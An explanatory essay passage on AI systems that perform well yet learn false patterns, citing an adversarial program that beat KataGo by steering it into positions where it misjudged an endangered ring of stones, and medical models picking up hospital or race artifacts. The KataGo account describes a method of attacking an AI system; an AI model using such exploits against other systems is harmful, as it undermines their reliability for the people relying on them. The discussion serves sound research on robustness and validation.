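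A system can far outperform people at a task and still have learned something false about it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, mostly by building positions in which KataGo wrongly treated a large, endangered ring of its own stones as safe. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself, in which such positions were presumably rare. Millions of these games had not corrected the mistake, which a person could also learn to exploit.

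In Go, a lost game exposes the error, but in medicine an equally subtle artifact might never cause an obvious failure. Foundation models for tumour slides can still identify which hospital a slide came from, and neural networks can detect a patient's race even from heavily degraded X-rays. A more capable model may find even fainter traces of equipment and procedure. If these traces are present at every test site and no researcher thinks of them, patterns based on them will pass the tests as often as real patterns do. By the Bayesian calculation, passing would then provide no evidence that a pattern is real.

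Neither argument shows which effect will dominate, and this probably differs between fields. A system that plays millions of games is constantly corrected by the rules, but one trained on old hospital records gets no correction for an artifact that all the records share.

AI systems could also help check patterns by suggesting confounders people have missed or designing negative controls. But if the system that proposed a pattern also chooses the tests, it may overlook the same artifact twice. A better safeguard is to design the data collection so that nobody has to recognise the artifact. If a laboratory runs blood samples from patients and healthy volunteers in random order, drift in the machine's readings during the day can't systematically bias the comparison, even if nobody notices it.
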